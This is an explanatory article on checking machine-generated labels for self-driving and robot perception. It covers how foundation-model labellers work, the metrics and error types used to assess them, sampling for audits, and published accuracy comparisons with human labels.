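# Oversight of machine-generated labels in safety-critical perception systems

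## What are machine-made labels and why check them?

The perception system of a self-driving vehicle or mobile robot is the software that turns camera images and other sensor readings into a list of nearby objects, with the type, position and motion of each. Developers build it with machine learning, giving a model many recordings with the correct answers and adjusting it until its output comes close to those answers. Each answer is called a label, and the automotive standards body ASAM describes labelling as the step that creates the "ground truth" for development. People used to draw labels by hand, but large models now produce many of them. A label produced by a model is called a machine label, auto-label or pseudo-label. Because the vehicle's software learns from the labels and engineers test it against them, the software can learn a labelling mistake and repeat it on the road without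 the tests having caught it.

*Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) describes one such mistake. In a recording from an autonomous vehicle, other traffic blocks the view of a nearby motorcycle, which is visible for less than a second. The motorcycle appears in both the camera images and the data from the lidar, a laser scanner. The labellers, in this case people working for a commercial labelling firm, missed it, and so did the first internal audit. The researchers found it by running a detection model over the same data, because the model consistently detected an object where the labellers had drawn nothing.

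When labels are machine-made, a model does the first pass instead of a person. If the model fails to detect a motorcycle, the motorcycle stays unlabeled until another check finds it.

### From the recording to the vehicle

A test vehicle records with several kinds of sensor at once. Cameras capture colour and writing, such as a traffic light's state or a sign's text, but their flat images do not record distance directly. Lidar measures distance by sending out pulses of light and timing their return. A pulse that comes back after 100 nanoseconds has travelled about 30 metres, so the surface that reflected it is about 15 metres away. Many such measurements form a point cloud, a three-dimensional scatter of dots in which a parked car looks like half a shell because the laser reaches only the sides that face it. Radar adds speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust, according to *10 AI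 Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), an account by the American robotaxi company Waymo of how it develops its software.

Labelling comes next. *Perception*, the specification of a public Waymo dataset, shows the usual forms of label. On a camera image, the label is a bounding box, a rectangle that fits tightly around the visible part of an object. In the point cloud, the box is three-dimensional and is defined by seven numbers: three for the centre, three for length, width and height, and one for the heading. A mask is finer than a box and assigns individual pixels or lidar points to an object or a surface. Each label has a class, such as "pedestrian" or "vehicle". A track links the boxes of one object over time under a single identification number. A frame is the data from one instant. At ten frames a second, a common rate for lidar, the motorcycle above would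 appear in fewer than ten frames.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as an object. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) reports, from interviews with engineers and researchers who work on car perception in Europe, that the rules for this are often vague. One open question was whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. Waymo's specification deliberately leaves some areas unlabelled, such as the opposite side of a highway. Some apparent errors in a dataset are disagreements about the rules.

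A model learns from labelled recordings, called its training set. When a machine writes the labels, a large model called the teacher supplies them, and a smaller model called the student trains on them and then runs in the vehicle or robot. The teacher is often a foundation model, which Sathyam and Li (2025), in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception*, define as a large general-purpose network that has learned from broad and varied data. Teachers are too big to make decisions on board in real time, as Waymo explains in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Developers can pass on more of what a teacher has learned than plain labels do, for example by training the student to match the probability that the teacher gives to each class. A plain label keeps only the final answer, so an object that the teacher rated 55% motorcycle and 40% bicycle is labelled "motorcycle",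 with no record of the uncertainty.

Engineers then measure the student on a test set, which consists of labelled recordings not used in training. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, kept each city's recordings within a single set so that no model would be tested on streets it had seen in training. The test set needs correct labels as much as the training set does. If its labels omit a motorcycle, missing the motorcycle doesn't lower the student's score, and detecting it counts as a false alarm.

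The software then goes into vehicles, which collect new recordings. In 2026 Waymo described this as a continuous cycle in which it selects relevant data, runs "advanced auto-labelers" over it, retrains its models, and puts them through simulation and a safety review. Waymo drives millions of miles a week and runs the cycle over exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes).

### Why machines took over the drawing

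Hand labelling could not keep up with that volume. For the Cityscapes dataset, Cordts and colleagues had annotators outline everything visible in 5,000 street images. Each image took more than an hour and a half on average, including quality control, for a total of at least 7,500 hours. The camera recorded 17 frames a second, so 5,000 consecutive frames would cover about five minutes of driving.

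Five years later Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, released a Waymo dataset of more than 570 hours, or over 20 million frames at ten frames a second. Boxes are quicker to draw than outlines, but the researchers still judged the cost of hand labelling "prohibitive". They used an automatic labeller that Qi, Zhou and others at Waymo (2021) had presented in *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences*. Because it works offline, after the drive, it can use far more computing power than the software in the car. It can also look at the whole recording, including what happened later, so a clear view of a motorcycle helps to place the box a second earlier, when only a wheel was showing.

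Cost is another reason to use machine-made labels. The practitioners interviewed for *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023) agreed that the price of labelling rises linearly with the amount of data and exponentially with the quality of the labels. A developer who wants a large amount of data with high-quality labels therefore has a strong reason to have a machine draw the labels and people check them. But checking costs money too, and some people interviewed by Saeeda and colleagues reported that tight budgets had halved the rate of manual review.

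### Measuring a set of labels

Suppose that a scene contains 20 road users and that a machine writes 18 boxes for it. Sixteen of the boxes mark a real road user. The other two mark a bush and a reflection. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the labels report:

- precision = 16 / 18 ≈ 0.89
- recall = 16 / 20 = 0.80

Four road users have no box.

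These figures depend on when a box counts as marking an object. The usual test is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of two boxes divided by the total area or volume they cover together. Suppose a car seen from above is 4 metres long and 2 metres wide, and its label is the right size but sits 1 metre too far forward. The two boxes overlap on 6 square metres and together cover 10, so the IoU is 0.6. The label is a match under a threshold of 0.5, but not under the threshold of 0.7 or more that Qi and colleagues use for vehicles. Under that stricter threshold, the car counts as missed and its box as a false report, so precision in the example drops to 15/18, or 0.83, and recall to 15/20, or 0.75.

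The same position error lowers IoU more for small objects. A shift of 20 centimetres leaves the car with an IoU of about 0.90, but reduces the IoU of a pedestrian's box, 60 centimetres square, to 0.5. This is one reason to set a lower IoU threshold for pedestrians, and a recall figure is hard to interpret without its threshold. For masks, IoU is the number of correctly marked pixels divided by the total number of correctly marked, wrongly marked and missed pixels.

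All of this assumes that somebody knows which 20 road users are really there. In practice, the reference is another set of labels, which also contains errors. The best reference is a gold set, which experts label without seeing the machine's answers, so those answers can't influence them.

### Kinds of error

| Kind of error | Example | Effect on the measures |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | A motorcycle behind a van has no box | Lowers recall |
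| Phantom object | A reflection in a shop window has a box with the class "pedestrian" | Lowers precision |
| Wrong class | A cyclist has the class "pedestrian" | Lowers recall for cyclists and precision for pedestrians |
| Badly placed box | A car's box sits a metre too far forward | Lowers both if the IoU falls below the threshold, otherwise neither |
| Broken track | A pedestrian walks behind a parked car and comes out with a new identification number | None, since every single frame is correct |

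Classifications of label errors differ with the type of data. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) covers still images and distinguishes missing boxes, misaligned boxes and wrong classes. Recordings over time also have tracks, and Ettinger and colleagues warn that those from a vehicle's onboard software may split one object into several or merge several into one. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) lists 18 types, including causes of errors such as poor synchronisation. If camera and lidar are out of step, the same object appears in two places.

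How the errors are spread also matters. Random errors follow no pattern, such as boxes that are a few centimetres too far left or right. Systematic errors recur under recognisable conditions. Suppose a dataset contains 100,000 road users, including 1,000 motorcyclists, and the machine fails to label 1,000 road users. Recall is 99% whichever ones it misses. If the misses are random, about ten will be motorcyclists, and the student can still learn from the other 990. If the misses are all motorcyclists, the student has no labelled motorcyclists to learn from. A kind of object or scene that a model misses most of the time is called a blind spot, and an overall average can hide it completely.

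Automatic labelling software can leave out an entire class of object. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) describes a labelling framework, MS3D++, that discards cyclists during its refinement stage, and a modified version that keeps them. The resulting labels were used for training without manual correction, so any class dropped during refinement would have stayed missing. Systematic errors can also persist for organisational reasons. Practitioners told Saeeda and colleagues that labelling teams often get no feedback and so repeat the same mistakes.

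Omissions are usually the most dangerous labelling errors. Kang and colleagues call objects that labellers missed entirely the "most egregious" errors in their data. Training commonly treats unlabelled space as background, so an unlabelled motorcycle serves as an example of empty road. A label for an object that isn't there may teach a vehicle to brake for nothing, and a misplaced box can put a pedestrian on the pavement when they are standing in the lane, but reviewers can see both of these errors on the screen.

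A missed object leaves no label to review. To check precision in the example above, a reviewer looks at whether each of the 18 boxes fits. To check recall, the reviewer has to search the whole scene for objects without boxes. Detection models usually attach a confidence score to each box, so reviewers can start with the doubtful ones, but an object without a box has no score. The labels alone also don't show whether an unlabeled area is empty road, an object that the rules exclude, or a motorcycle that the model missed.

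### Three tasks of oversight

Developers could answer most questions about a set of labels by searching every scene this thoroughly, but Kang and colleagues found it too expensive to audit every data point. Developers therefore have to choose what to inspect, and the choice depends on which of three tasks they are doing.

One task is to find and repair wrong labels, and it makes sense to look where errors are likely. A disagreement check automatically compares a label with another model, another sensor, another moment in time or a physical rule, and flags conflicts for a person to examine. Even if reviewers find many errors this way, they learn little about the labels that the check did not flag.

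Another task is to estimate how many errors remain. This requires an audit sample, which is a set of labels or scenes drawn by a known random procedure so that inspectors can use it to estimate the error rate in the rest. Random sampling is a poor way to find rare faults because most sampled items will be correct. To estimate the number of unlabeled objects, inspectors must sample scenes or parts of scenes, because a sample of existing boxes cannot include an object that has no box.

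The remaining task is to decide whether a batch may be used at all. Factories have long used acceptance sampling for this. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the statistics handbook of the US standards institute NIST, traces its early use to the testing of bullets in the Second World War. Testing destroyed the bullets, so inspectors could not test them all, but shipping them untested risked failures in battle. Inspectors therefore tested a random sample from each lot and accepted or rejected the lot on the result. NIST stresses that the purpose is to make this decision, "not to estimate the quality of the lot". For labels, a team might draw 200 scenes and release the batch if no more than two contain an unlabelled road user within 30 metres. The limit should depend on the use, because a batch that is good enough for training may be too poor for a test set.

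The comparison with bullets is imperfect because a tester can hardly overlook whether a bullet fires, while a person inspecting a scene can look straight at it and miss a motorcycle, as the first auditors did in the recording that Kang and colleagues describe. The scene is then recorded as correct.

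## How do foundation models label driving and robot data?

To find mistakes in machine-generated labels, a reviewer needs to know how the machine produced them, because each step can lose or distort an object in its own way. Most labelling systems combine several ready-made foundation models with older geometric methods, and each step works only with what the previous one passes on. These systems usually produce geometric labels, which give the position, size and class of every object. Developers now also use large models to write reasoning labels, which explain why a vehicle braked or changed lanes.

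### From a word to a box

*VESPA* (Tempfli, Rivera and Lienkamp, 2025) describes a labeller that works from a car's camera and lidar recordings and a list of words, and needs no hand-drawn boxes or map.

To remove the road, the software first combines five successive lidar scans, fits flat surfaces to the ground and discards every point within 30 centimetres of them. It also discards points more than 40 metres away. These rules are crude and could discard almost all the points on a person lying in the road, who is barely 30 centimetres high, before any model has processed the scene.

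Next, a detector called Grounding DINO, which takes text as well as images, searches each camera image for the objects on the list. The labeller keeps every detection with a confidence of at least 0.3, a low threshold that lets in doubtful objects to miss fewer real ones. A second model, Segment Anything, turns each detection into a mask.

A developer can add a new kind of object just by typing its name, but somebody has to think of it first. The supplement to the 2026 version of *VESPA* lists eight words, including "car", "pedestrian" and "excavator". One of the datasets in the same supplement has 2,413 human labels for scooters and 350 for trams, but neither word is on the list. Objects missing from the list get an ill-fitting class or no label. *Unsupervised 3D Perception with 2D Vision-Language Distillation for Autonomous Driving* (Najibi, Ji and colleagues at Waymo, 2023) relies less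 on such a list because it also uses motion in the point cloud to find road users.

The masks are flat, so the software has to find the lidar points that belong to each one by calculating where every point would appear in the camera image. In the simplest camera model, a point X metres to the right of the camera and Z metres ahead appears f·X/Z pixels to the right of the image centre, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a point 1 metre to the right and 20 metres ahead lands 50 pixels to the right. If a pedestrian's mask covers that spot, the software labels the point as part of the pedestrian.

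Using an image mask to select lidar points only works if the software knows exactly how the camera and lidar are positioned and angled relative to each other. A pedestrian half a metre wide and 40 metres away is 12.5 pixels wide in the image. If the camera's assumed direction is wrong by half a degree, every point shifts by nearly 9 pixels, and about 70% of the mask fills with points from whatever is beside or behind the pedestrian. If that is a wall ten metres further back, a box around all the points would reach from the pedestrian to the wall. According to the supplement, even a very small error in calibration or timing can displace a box by several metres.

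Even with perfect calibration, a car's mask can include lidar points from surfaces behind the car, because the lidar usually sits higher than the cameras and can measure what the car hides from them. To remove them, the labeller groups the mask's points by how close together they lie when seen from above, and keeps only the largest group. The maximum gap within a group is the typical width of that class of object, which the researchers got by asking the language model GPT-4. This method should work well for a car on an open road, but if a thin, distant pedestrian is in front of a wall, the largest group may be points from the wall.

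The software then fits a box to the remaining points, merges duplicates where two cameras' views overlap, and matches objects from frame to frame by their appearance. If an object moves faster than half a metre per second, the software uses its direction of travel as the heading of its box.

Finally, the labeller enlarges boxes that are too small. When the laser reaches only the back of a car, the points might cover 1 metre of its 4.5-metre length. The labeller stretches the box to the average length of a car, which also comes from GPT-4. It leaves the near side where the laser measured it, so the centre of the box moves 1.75 metres further from the laser.

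To measure each correction's contribution, the researchers left out one or more corrections, trained a student model on the resulting labels, and compared its detections with the human labels in nuScenes, a public driving dataset. The scores below are mean average precision, which combines precision and recall across confidence levels on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Steps left out | Student's score |
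|---|---|
| None | 46.8 |
| Merging of camera views | 45.5 |
| Enlargement of boxes | 40.7 |
| Removal of wrong points | 27.9 |
| Matching between frames | 25.5 |
| Matching between frames and enlargement of boxes | 40.4 |

Leaving out only the matching step harms the labels far more than leaving out both matching and enlargement. This is probably because many boxes have the wrong heading without matching, so enlargement extends them in the wrong direction, for example into the next lane. A correction that improves the labels when the earlier steps work can therefore make them worse when those steps fail.

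An average size is also a poor guess for an unusual vehicle. In *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information*, Chen, Khaitan and Djuric (2026) of Aurora, an American developer of self-driving vehicles, try to find the actual size instead. They give a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, up to ten pictures of a vehicle. The VLM identifies the make, model and generation, then states the factory dimensions. The best of five VLMs, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was wrong about the length by 26 centimetres on average. A baseline that was given each vehicle's true type, such as "van", and used a fixed size for that type was wrong by 30 centimetres.

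The prompt also lets the model decline to answer if something blocks its view. The researchers added this option because models had invented dimensions for hidden vehicles or described the vehicle in front instead.

### Finding objects by their movement

*UniLiPs*, by Ghilotti, Brucker and colleagues, makes more use of the recording as a whole. It also starts with camera images, but it combines several models to choose each class. Three segmentation models, each trained on a different public dataset, propose classes for a mask. An image-captioning model adds suggestions, and two models that compare images with text shorten the list and score each pixel. The mask then takes the class assigned to the majority of its pixels.

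The researchers call the method unsupervised because nobody labels the new recordings by hand. But one of the three segmentation models was trained on the hand-labelled images of Cityscapes, so human labels, including any mistakes in them, still influence the result.

To handle hidden surfaces, UniLiPs gives a lidar point the class of its pixel only if the point is at most half a metre further away than the nearest point around it. It then merges all the scans of a drive into one three-dimensional map, which combines the classes each point received at different times. Neighbours within 20 centimetres also influence a point's class, and closer neighbours count for more. Occasional mistakes in single images therefore have little effect, but mistakes that recur in most images remain in the labels.

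The map also helps to separate moving objects from the fixed scene. A wall reflects the laser from the same place in every scan, while a passing motorcycle leaves points that later scans do not find again. UniLiPs gives each map point a probability of being static. When a later measurement has no map point within 30 centimetres, the nearest map point loses some of its probability, and for measurements up to 200 metres from the sensor the rule is simple:

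- new probability = 0.7 × old probability

A point that starts at 0.9 falls to 0.63 after one such miss and to 0.44 after two. The second miss puts it below the threshold of 0.5, so the software removes it from the map. The software then compares every scan with the cleaned map, groups the points that have no counterpart there, draws a box around each group, and smooths the path of each box over time.

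Only objects that move during the recording therefore get boxes. A pedestrian who waits at the kerb throughout becomes part of the fixed scene. Their points can still carry the right class, but the pedestrian gets no box. A student model trained only on the boxes would treat this person as background.

### What an offline labeller gains

Both systems run after the drive, when there are few limits on the size or speed of a labeller's models, as *DetZero* (2023) points out. VESPA takes almost nine minutes to label a 20-second nuScenes scene, which is too long for a car in traffic to wait. More than five of those minutes go into the detections and masks.

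Current systems generally detect objects, link the detections into tracks and then refine the tracks, according to *A Differentiable Optimization Framework for Registering Sequential Bounding Boxes* (2026). Later frames help most during refinement. If only a van's corner is visible at first and its whole side is visible later, the software can measure the van's length in the later frame and use it in the earlier one, because the length does not change. LabelFormer, a system from the self-driving truck developer Waabi, refines an object's whole path in this way.

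Refinement can't recover an object that the detector never found, because there is no track to refine. It can also spread a mistake. If the software links a van in one frame to a car in the next, that one mistake can give the object the wrong size in every frame.

### Labels that explain a decision

A model that writes reasoning labels can name the wrong cause if it sees what happens later. Suppose a car slows down for a junction, and two seconds later a child runs into the road. A labeller with the whole video might write that the car slowed down because of the child. But the child was not yet visible, and a student model trained on such labels would learn to give reasons based on events its cameras have not yet captured. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) calls this causal confusion, and much of its labelling procedure is designed to prevent it.

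Alpamayo-R1 is a driving model from the American chip maker NVIDIA. It takes video from several cameras and produces a planned path and an explanation. Each of its reasoning labels contains a driving decision, the causes of that decision, and a short text that connects them. The decision comes from a fixed list of 15, such as "yield" or "lane change". The list is fixed because the explanations in earlier datasets were often too vague to use, such as advice to be cautious and watch out for other vehicles.

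The automatic procedure first looks for the moment of a decision, which NVIDIA calls a keyframe. Simple rules assign a basic action, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", to each tenth of a second of the car's recorded motion. A change from one action to another marks a keyframe. The labelling then uses the 2 seconds of data before the keyframe and the 6 seconds after it.

A vision-language model such as OpenAI's GPT-5 receives the video at 2 frames a second, along with the car's path, its state of motion and the list of basic actions. The prompt restricts its search for possible causes to the 2 seconds of history. The model then uses the 6 seconds of future to work out which decision the driver made. Finally, it ranks the causes and keeps only those that directly influenced the decision.

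The procedure can miss important events. Because the keyframes depend on the car's own motion, a hazard produces no keyframe if the driver did not react to it. At two frames a second, a motorcycle visible for less than a second appears in at most two frames. NVIDIA's human annotators remove recordings of illegal or unsafe driving, but *Alpamayo-R1* describes this step only for human annotation. Without it, a model could write a convincing justification for a driver's mistake.

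### How NVIDIA checks the explanations

*Alpamayo-R1* treats machine labels as good enough for large-scale training, but calls for humans to verify about 10% of the data. This verified portion is used for further training and for evaluating both the machine labels and the finished model.

Human annotators follow the same order as the machine, using a tool that separates the 2 seconds of history from the 6 seconds of future. A different annotator then checks every label. Under the rules for this check, if a car waits behind another car at a red light, the label should give the stopped car ahead as the cause, not the light. Experienced auditors also examine 10 to 20% of the labels, which NVIDIA selects based on the annotator's performance.

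This selection can direct auditors to weaker annotators, but because the sample is not random, it gives no reliable estimate of the remaining errors. These checks also apply to the labels that people wrote, while another model is the main check on the much larger number that come from a model.

That judge is also GPT-5. NVIDIA built an evaluation set of 2,000 samples and broke the assessment into true-or-false questions about whether the decision is right, whether the causes were present, and whether the causes explain the decision. NVIDIA chose this format because language models can invent things when they grade free text. GPT-5's verdicts matched those of human evaluators on the same machine labels 92% of the time.

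Whether 92% agreement with human reviewers is good depends on how many of the labels were wrong. A judge that approved everything would also reach 92% if people rejected 8% of the labels, but the same figure would be impressive if they rejected 40%. For safety, the share of wrong labels that the judge approved would be more useful, and it can't be calculated from the overall agreement rate alone. A model used as both labeller and judge may also miss the same things twice.

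NVIDIA argues that the labels do not have to be perfect, because human explanations of driving are also ambiguous and reinforcement learning later in training further improves the model's reasoning. In its own evaluation, the structured labels scored 132.8% higher on cause and effect than free-form explanations. This is a good argument for the structured format and for training on imperfect labels, but it would be a weak one for using them in a test set, where no later step corrects their errors.

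In August 2026 NVIDIA released a larger model, Alpamayo 2 Super, which can write reasoning labels itself. According to the model card, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), the model has 34 billion parameters and was trained on data that included about 3.7 million reasoning labels. In an article for developers, NVIDIA compared the model's labels with experts' labels on 8,000 internal clips. An internal judge model gave Alpamayo 2 Super's labels a similarity score of 0.652, compared with 0.450 for those of Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose VLM.

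These figures may be a mistake. The same article gives the same pair, 0.652 and 0.450, for a different task, in which the models answered 8,000 questions about driving scenes. Two separate tests are unlikely to agree to three decimal places for both models. The text of the model card has no similarity score for either task, and NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), a fact sheet about the Alpamayo models, lists 0.652 only for answering questions. Until NVIDIA clarifies this, the labelling score is not good evidence. Even if the score is correct, it does not mean that 65% of the labels are right, since a label could closely resemble the expert's but have "left" instead of "right".

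Alpamayo 2 Super normally uses the path the car took. For recordings that do not include the future path, NVIDIA's sample code has the model predict one and then treats the prediction as the path the car drove. This removes a valuable check on the model. If the model misses a motorcycle that the driver brakes for, the recorded path at least shows the braking. A predicted path may show the car driving on, and the model will then write a label explaining why that was the right decision.

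NVIDIA has also published a version of its labelling procedure for other developers. According to the fact sheet, this version needs no human annotation, and users can choose which VLM writes the labels. Users would have to organise their own human checks.

### Labels for robots

A robot arm that learns from recorded movements needs other labels besides the locations of objects. Each recording should have an instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and a label for whether the attempt succeeded. A vision-language model (VLM) can supply both from the video. The training data must also include the motor commands that produced the movement.

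Videos of people doing housework contain no motor commands. To estimate them, developers can train an inverse dynamics model on robot recordings that include the commands. The model takes two successive images and estimates the command that leads from one to the other. Developers can then run it on videos without commands and use its estimates as labels.

A robot trained on a wrong instruction still learns a useful movement, though under the wrong name, whereas one trained on a false verdict of success learns to imitate a failure. A false verdict can occur when, for instance, a cup falls over just after the recording ends. Motor commands are difficult to infer because a camera shows movement but not force, so a gentle grip on an egg looks much like a hard one until the shell breaks. VLMs also have trouble with recordings of a robot testing an object, such as pulling on a drawer to find out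 whether it is locked.

Robots allow some checks that are difficult on the road. A sensor in the gripper can confirm that the fingers closed on something, and developers can replay the estimated commands on a real or simulated robot to see whether the same movement results. However, much less public evidence exists about the accuracy and human review of robot labels than of driving labels.

### Who draws and who checks

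At Aurora, a detector draws the first version of each box and an in-house team of professional labellers adjusts it. Chen and colleagues designed their vision-language model to give these labellers a better starting point, especially when other traffic hides part of a vehicle. They add that developers can also train directly on machine labels if they accept some loss of quality. In that case, nobody may look at the individual boxes. Waabi says its machine labels add to a dataset that already has annotations.

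Waymo has published a good deal about its methods but little about its labellers. Waymo (2021) described the labels from its offline system as at least as good as those of expert human labellers, based on a comparison by Qi and colleagues. Waymo's 2026 account of its development cycle does not mention human labellers or what share of the labels people check. Waymo says in it that an automated critic lets engineers concentrate on the most complex cases, but the critic assesses driving behaviour rather than labels.

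NVIDIA gives more figures than the others, but outsiders can verify few of them. The 3.7 million reasoning labels are private. In March 2026, NVIDIA announced a separate public set of manually verified labels in *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs*, with 1,728 for training and 349 for validation, according to the fact sheet. Researchers can use this set to study what NVIDIA considers a good label, but not to estimate how many of the private labels are wrong.

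This affects more than NVIDIA's own research, because the Alpamayo models are meant to train smaller models that run in vehicles. In August 2026, NVIDIA expected the first production vehicles using these smaller models around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

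## How accurate are machine labels and what do they miss?

Outsiders can't check NVIDIA's or Waymo's private labels, but researchers have run similar labellers on datasets that already have human labels. Some compare the two sets of labels object by object. Others train one student model on each set and compare the models on the same test data. Training the models takes longer, but it shows how much the label errors matter for training.

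The human labels are the reference, so a machine label counts as wrong when it disagrees with a mistaken human label. Most of the scores below are mean average precision, which depends on the dataset, the number of classes and the rule for matching machine labels to human ones. A score of 50 in one experiment can therefore be a worse result than 30 in another. The labelling models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

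### Training on machine labels instead of human ones

In *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection*, Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues (2025) trained small detectors on four image datasets, once with the original human labels and many times with machine labels. They all work for Voxel51, which sells labelling software, so they have a commercial interest in machine labels doing well.

Three ready-made detectors drew the boxes, using a list of class names for each dataset. The table shows the results for one of these detectors, YOLO-World, and for the smallest student model. YOLO-World kept every box with a confidence above 0.2. A box counts as correct if it has the right class and its IoU with a human-drawn box is above 0.5.

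| Dataset | Share of human-labelled objects that the machine also labelled | Student's score with machine labels | Student's score with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC (web photos, 20 classes) | 89% | 71.5 | 75.6 |
| COCO (everyday photos, 80 classes) | 67% | 46.0 | 49.6 |
| LVIS (photos, 1,203 classes) | 22% | 5.9 | 8.7 |
| BDD (driving, 10 classes) | 25% | 27.1 | 43.4 |

The student trained on machine labels reached 95% of the score of the student trained on human labels on VOC and 93% on COCO, but only 62% on the driving images in BDD. Human labels worked reasonably well on BDD, unlike on LVIS, which is so hard that even human labels produced a poor student. The machine labels are therefore the likely problem on BDD. Griffin and colleagues suspect that views from a car differ too much from the images the labelling models were trained on. Their best machine labels for BDD, from Grounding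 DINO, raised the student's score only to 29.8.

The researchers conclude that machine labels are a viable alternative to human ones. Their results support this for everyday photos, but much less so for driving. They estimate that drawing the BDD boxes by hand would take about 2,500 hours, or cost $46,000 through a labelling service, while YOLO-World took 19 minutes and used 29 cents' worth of computing. A developer could spend a small part of the savings on human checks.

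The experiments also show that judging labels by precision alone is misleading. At a threshold of 0.2, about 80% of YOLO-World's boxes on BDD were correct. Raising the threshold to 0.8 increased this to 94.5%, but cut the number of boxes from about 401,000 to 21,000 and recall from 25% to 1.5%. In all 11 combinations of labeller and dataset tested at three thresholds, the highest threshold gave the most precise labels and the worst student. A reviewer who checks only whether the existing boxes are correct would therefore prefer the setting that produces the worst student.

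The lowest confidence threshold isn't always best. Student models trained on Grounding DINO's labels for VOC and COCO performed better with a threshold of 0.5 than with 0.2. At 0.2, Grounding DINO drew several times as many boxes, and most of them were wrong.

### Labels in three dimensions

A box in a point cloud also needs the right distance, size and heading. Tempfli and colleagues tested their labeller, VESPA, by training a detector on its labels for the 700 training scenes of nuScenes. They first ignored the classes and counted a detection as correct if its centre was within a set distance of the centre of a human-drawn box. They averaged the results over distance limits between half a metre and 4 metres.

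| Training labels | Student's score |
|---|---|
| All human labels | 82.1 |
| 10% of the human labels | 62.0 |
| 5% of the human labels | 51.8 |
| VESPA's labels | 53.0 |

A detector trained on machine labels for the whole training set thus performed about as well as one trained on human labels for 5% of it, or roughly 35 scenes. This is useful to a developer with no labels, but a developer who can afford to have people label 70 scenes would get a better detector that way.

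Scores are lower still when the class has to be right. *AutoExpert* (Ma, Hua and Kong, 2025) describes a method that labels lidar data using the written guidelines and few examples that human annotators would receive. The method scored 25.4 on a relabelled version of nuScenes, up from 12.1 before the researchers improved its components. In 2026, iMerit, a labelling company, won a public competition with a system based on this method. Competitors had to label 25 classes in PandaSet, another driving dataset, without training on any of its three-dimensional labels. The company reports that its system scored 29.1 on the validation data.

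UniLiPs did much better, but on a different task and with some human help. Ghilotti and colleagues trained a student model to classify each lidar point, using several mixtures of human and machine labels. The scores are mean IoU against human labels, over the classes UniLiPs can assign.

| Training labels | Student's mean IoU |
|---|---|
| 100% human | 68.6 |
| 10% human and 90% machine | 68.3 |
| 100% machine | 55.1 |
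| 10% human and no others | 48.3 |

With human labels for a tenth of the data, machine labels for the rest were almost as good as human ones. Without that tenth, the student lost 13 points. A developer with a limited budget therefore has good reason to combine the two. But the table omits several classes that UniLiPs never assigns, including bicyclists and motorcyclists. Over all classes, the mixture still reached 98% of the score for human labels, even though 90% of the training data had no correct label for anyone on a bicycle or motorcycle. The student could only have learned these classes from the human tenth.

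### Unfamiliar objects and sensors

A labelling model that does well on common objects can do badly on specialised ones. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) presents a Meta model that finds and outlines every object matching a short phrase, such as "yellow school bus". The model is a successor to the Segment Anything model that VESPA uses for its masks.

On Meta's own benchmark, SAM 3 scored 54.1, compared with an estimated 72.8 for people. The score is the product of two measures. One combines the precision and recall of the masks in images that do contain the object. The other rates how well the model judges whether the object is there at all, with 1 for perfect answers and 0 for guessing:

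- people: 77 × 0.94 ≈ 72
- SAM 3: 66 × 0.82 ≈ 54

SAM 3 is therefore worse at both. People score below 100 because phrases are often ambiguous and annotators disagree about them. Adding two more models, one to judge whether the object was present and one to reject bad masks, raised the score to 62.3, almost halfway to the human level.

This benchmark probably flatters SAM 3, since the model's training data came from the same process. Carion and colleagues also tested it on two outside collections, where they measured average precision for boxes. These scores can't be compared with the 54.1, but they can be compared with each other:

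| Collection | No examples | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| ODinW13 (everyday detection tasks) | 61.0 | 71.8 |
| RF100-VL (specialised domains) | 15.2 | 36.5 |

Without examples, SAM 3 scored a quarter as high on the specialised tasks as on the everyday ones. On the specialised tasks, it did no better than a version of the older Grounding DINO, which scored 15.7, although SAM 3 was far ahead on Meta's benchmark. The researchers name aircraft types, medical terms and thermal images as weak points.

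A labeller that works well on cars in ordinary photos may not work as well on thermal images or on scenes with airport or mining equipment. A few hand-labelled examples help a great deal, but even with them, scores on specialised images stayed far below those on everyday ones.

Comparable measurements for robots are scarce. Video from smart glasses, which shows everyday activities from the wearer's position, is probably the part of Meta's benchmark closest to a robot's view. SAM 3 scored 36.4 on it and people scored 58.5. On images of food and drink, which a household robot would have to handle, SAM 3 scored 56.1 and people scored 78.3. Neither test covers the labels for instructions, success or motor commands that robots also learn from.

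### Averages that hide a missing class

The BDD average of 27.1 in the first table includes scores of 0.0 for two classes, "rider" and "motor" (BDD's name for a motorcycle). The student with human labels scored 31.3 and 32.0 on these classes. On "person", the student with machine labels scored 42.7, not far below the 51.1 of the student with human labels. Each of the ten classes counts for a tenth of the average, so "rider" and "motor" account for 6.3 of the 16.3 points between the students. The rest of the gap is spread over classes that the student with machine labels at least partly learned.

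Machine labellers may miss some objects because the class names are ambiguous. "Rider" could refer to someone on a horse, and "motor" could mean an engine. Griffin and colleagues report that some of their labellers never used "rider" at any threshold, and they suggest more descriptive names.

iMerit had the same problem with SAM 3 and PandaSet. The company replaced "pylons" with "bollard", "pedicab" with "rickshaw" and "rolling containers" with "garbage bin", among other changes. New wording alone increased the number of correct matches on the validation data from 52 to 88. Even so, SAM 3 kept missing seven of the 25 classes, including construction vehicles, trams, road barriers and personal mobility devices. The company then trained an add-on for these seven classes with labelled images, and this improved the competition score more than any other single step.

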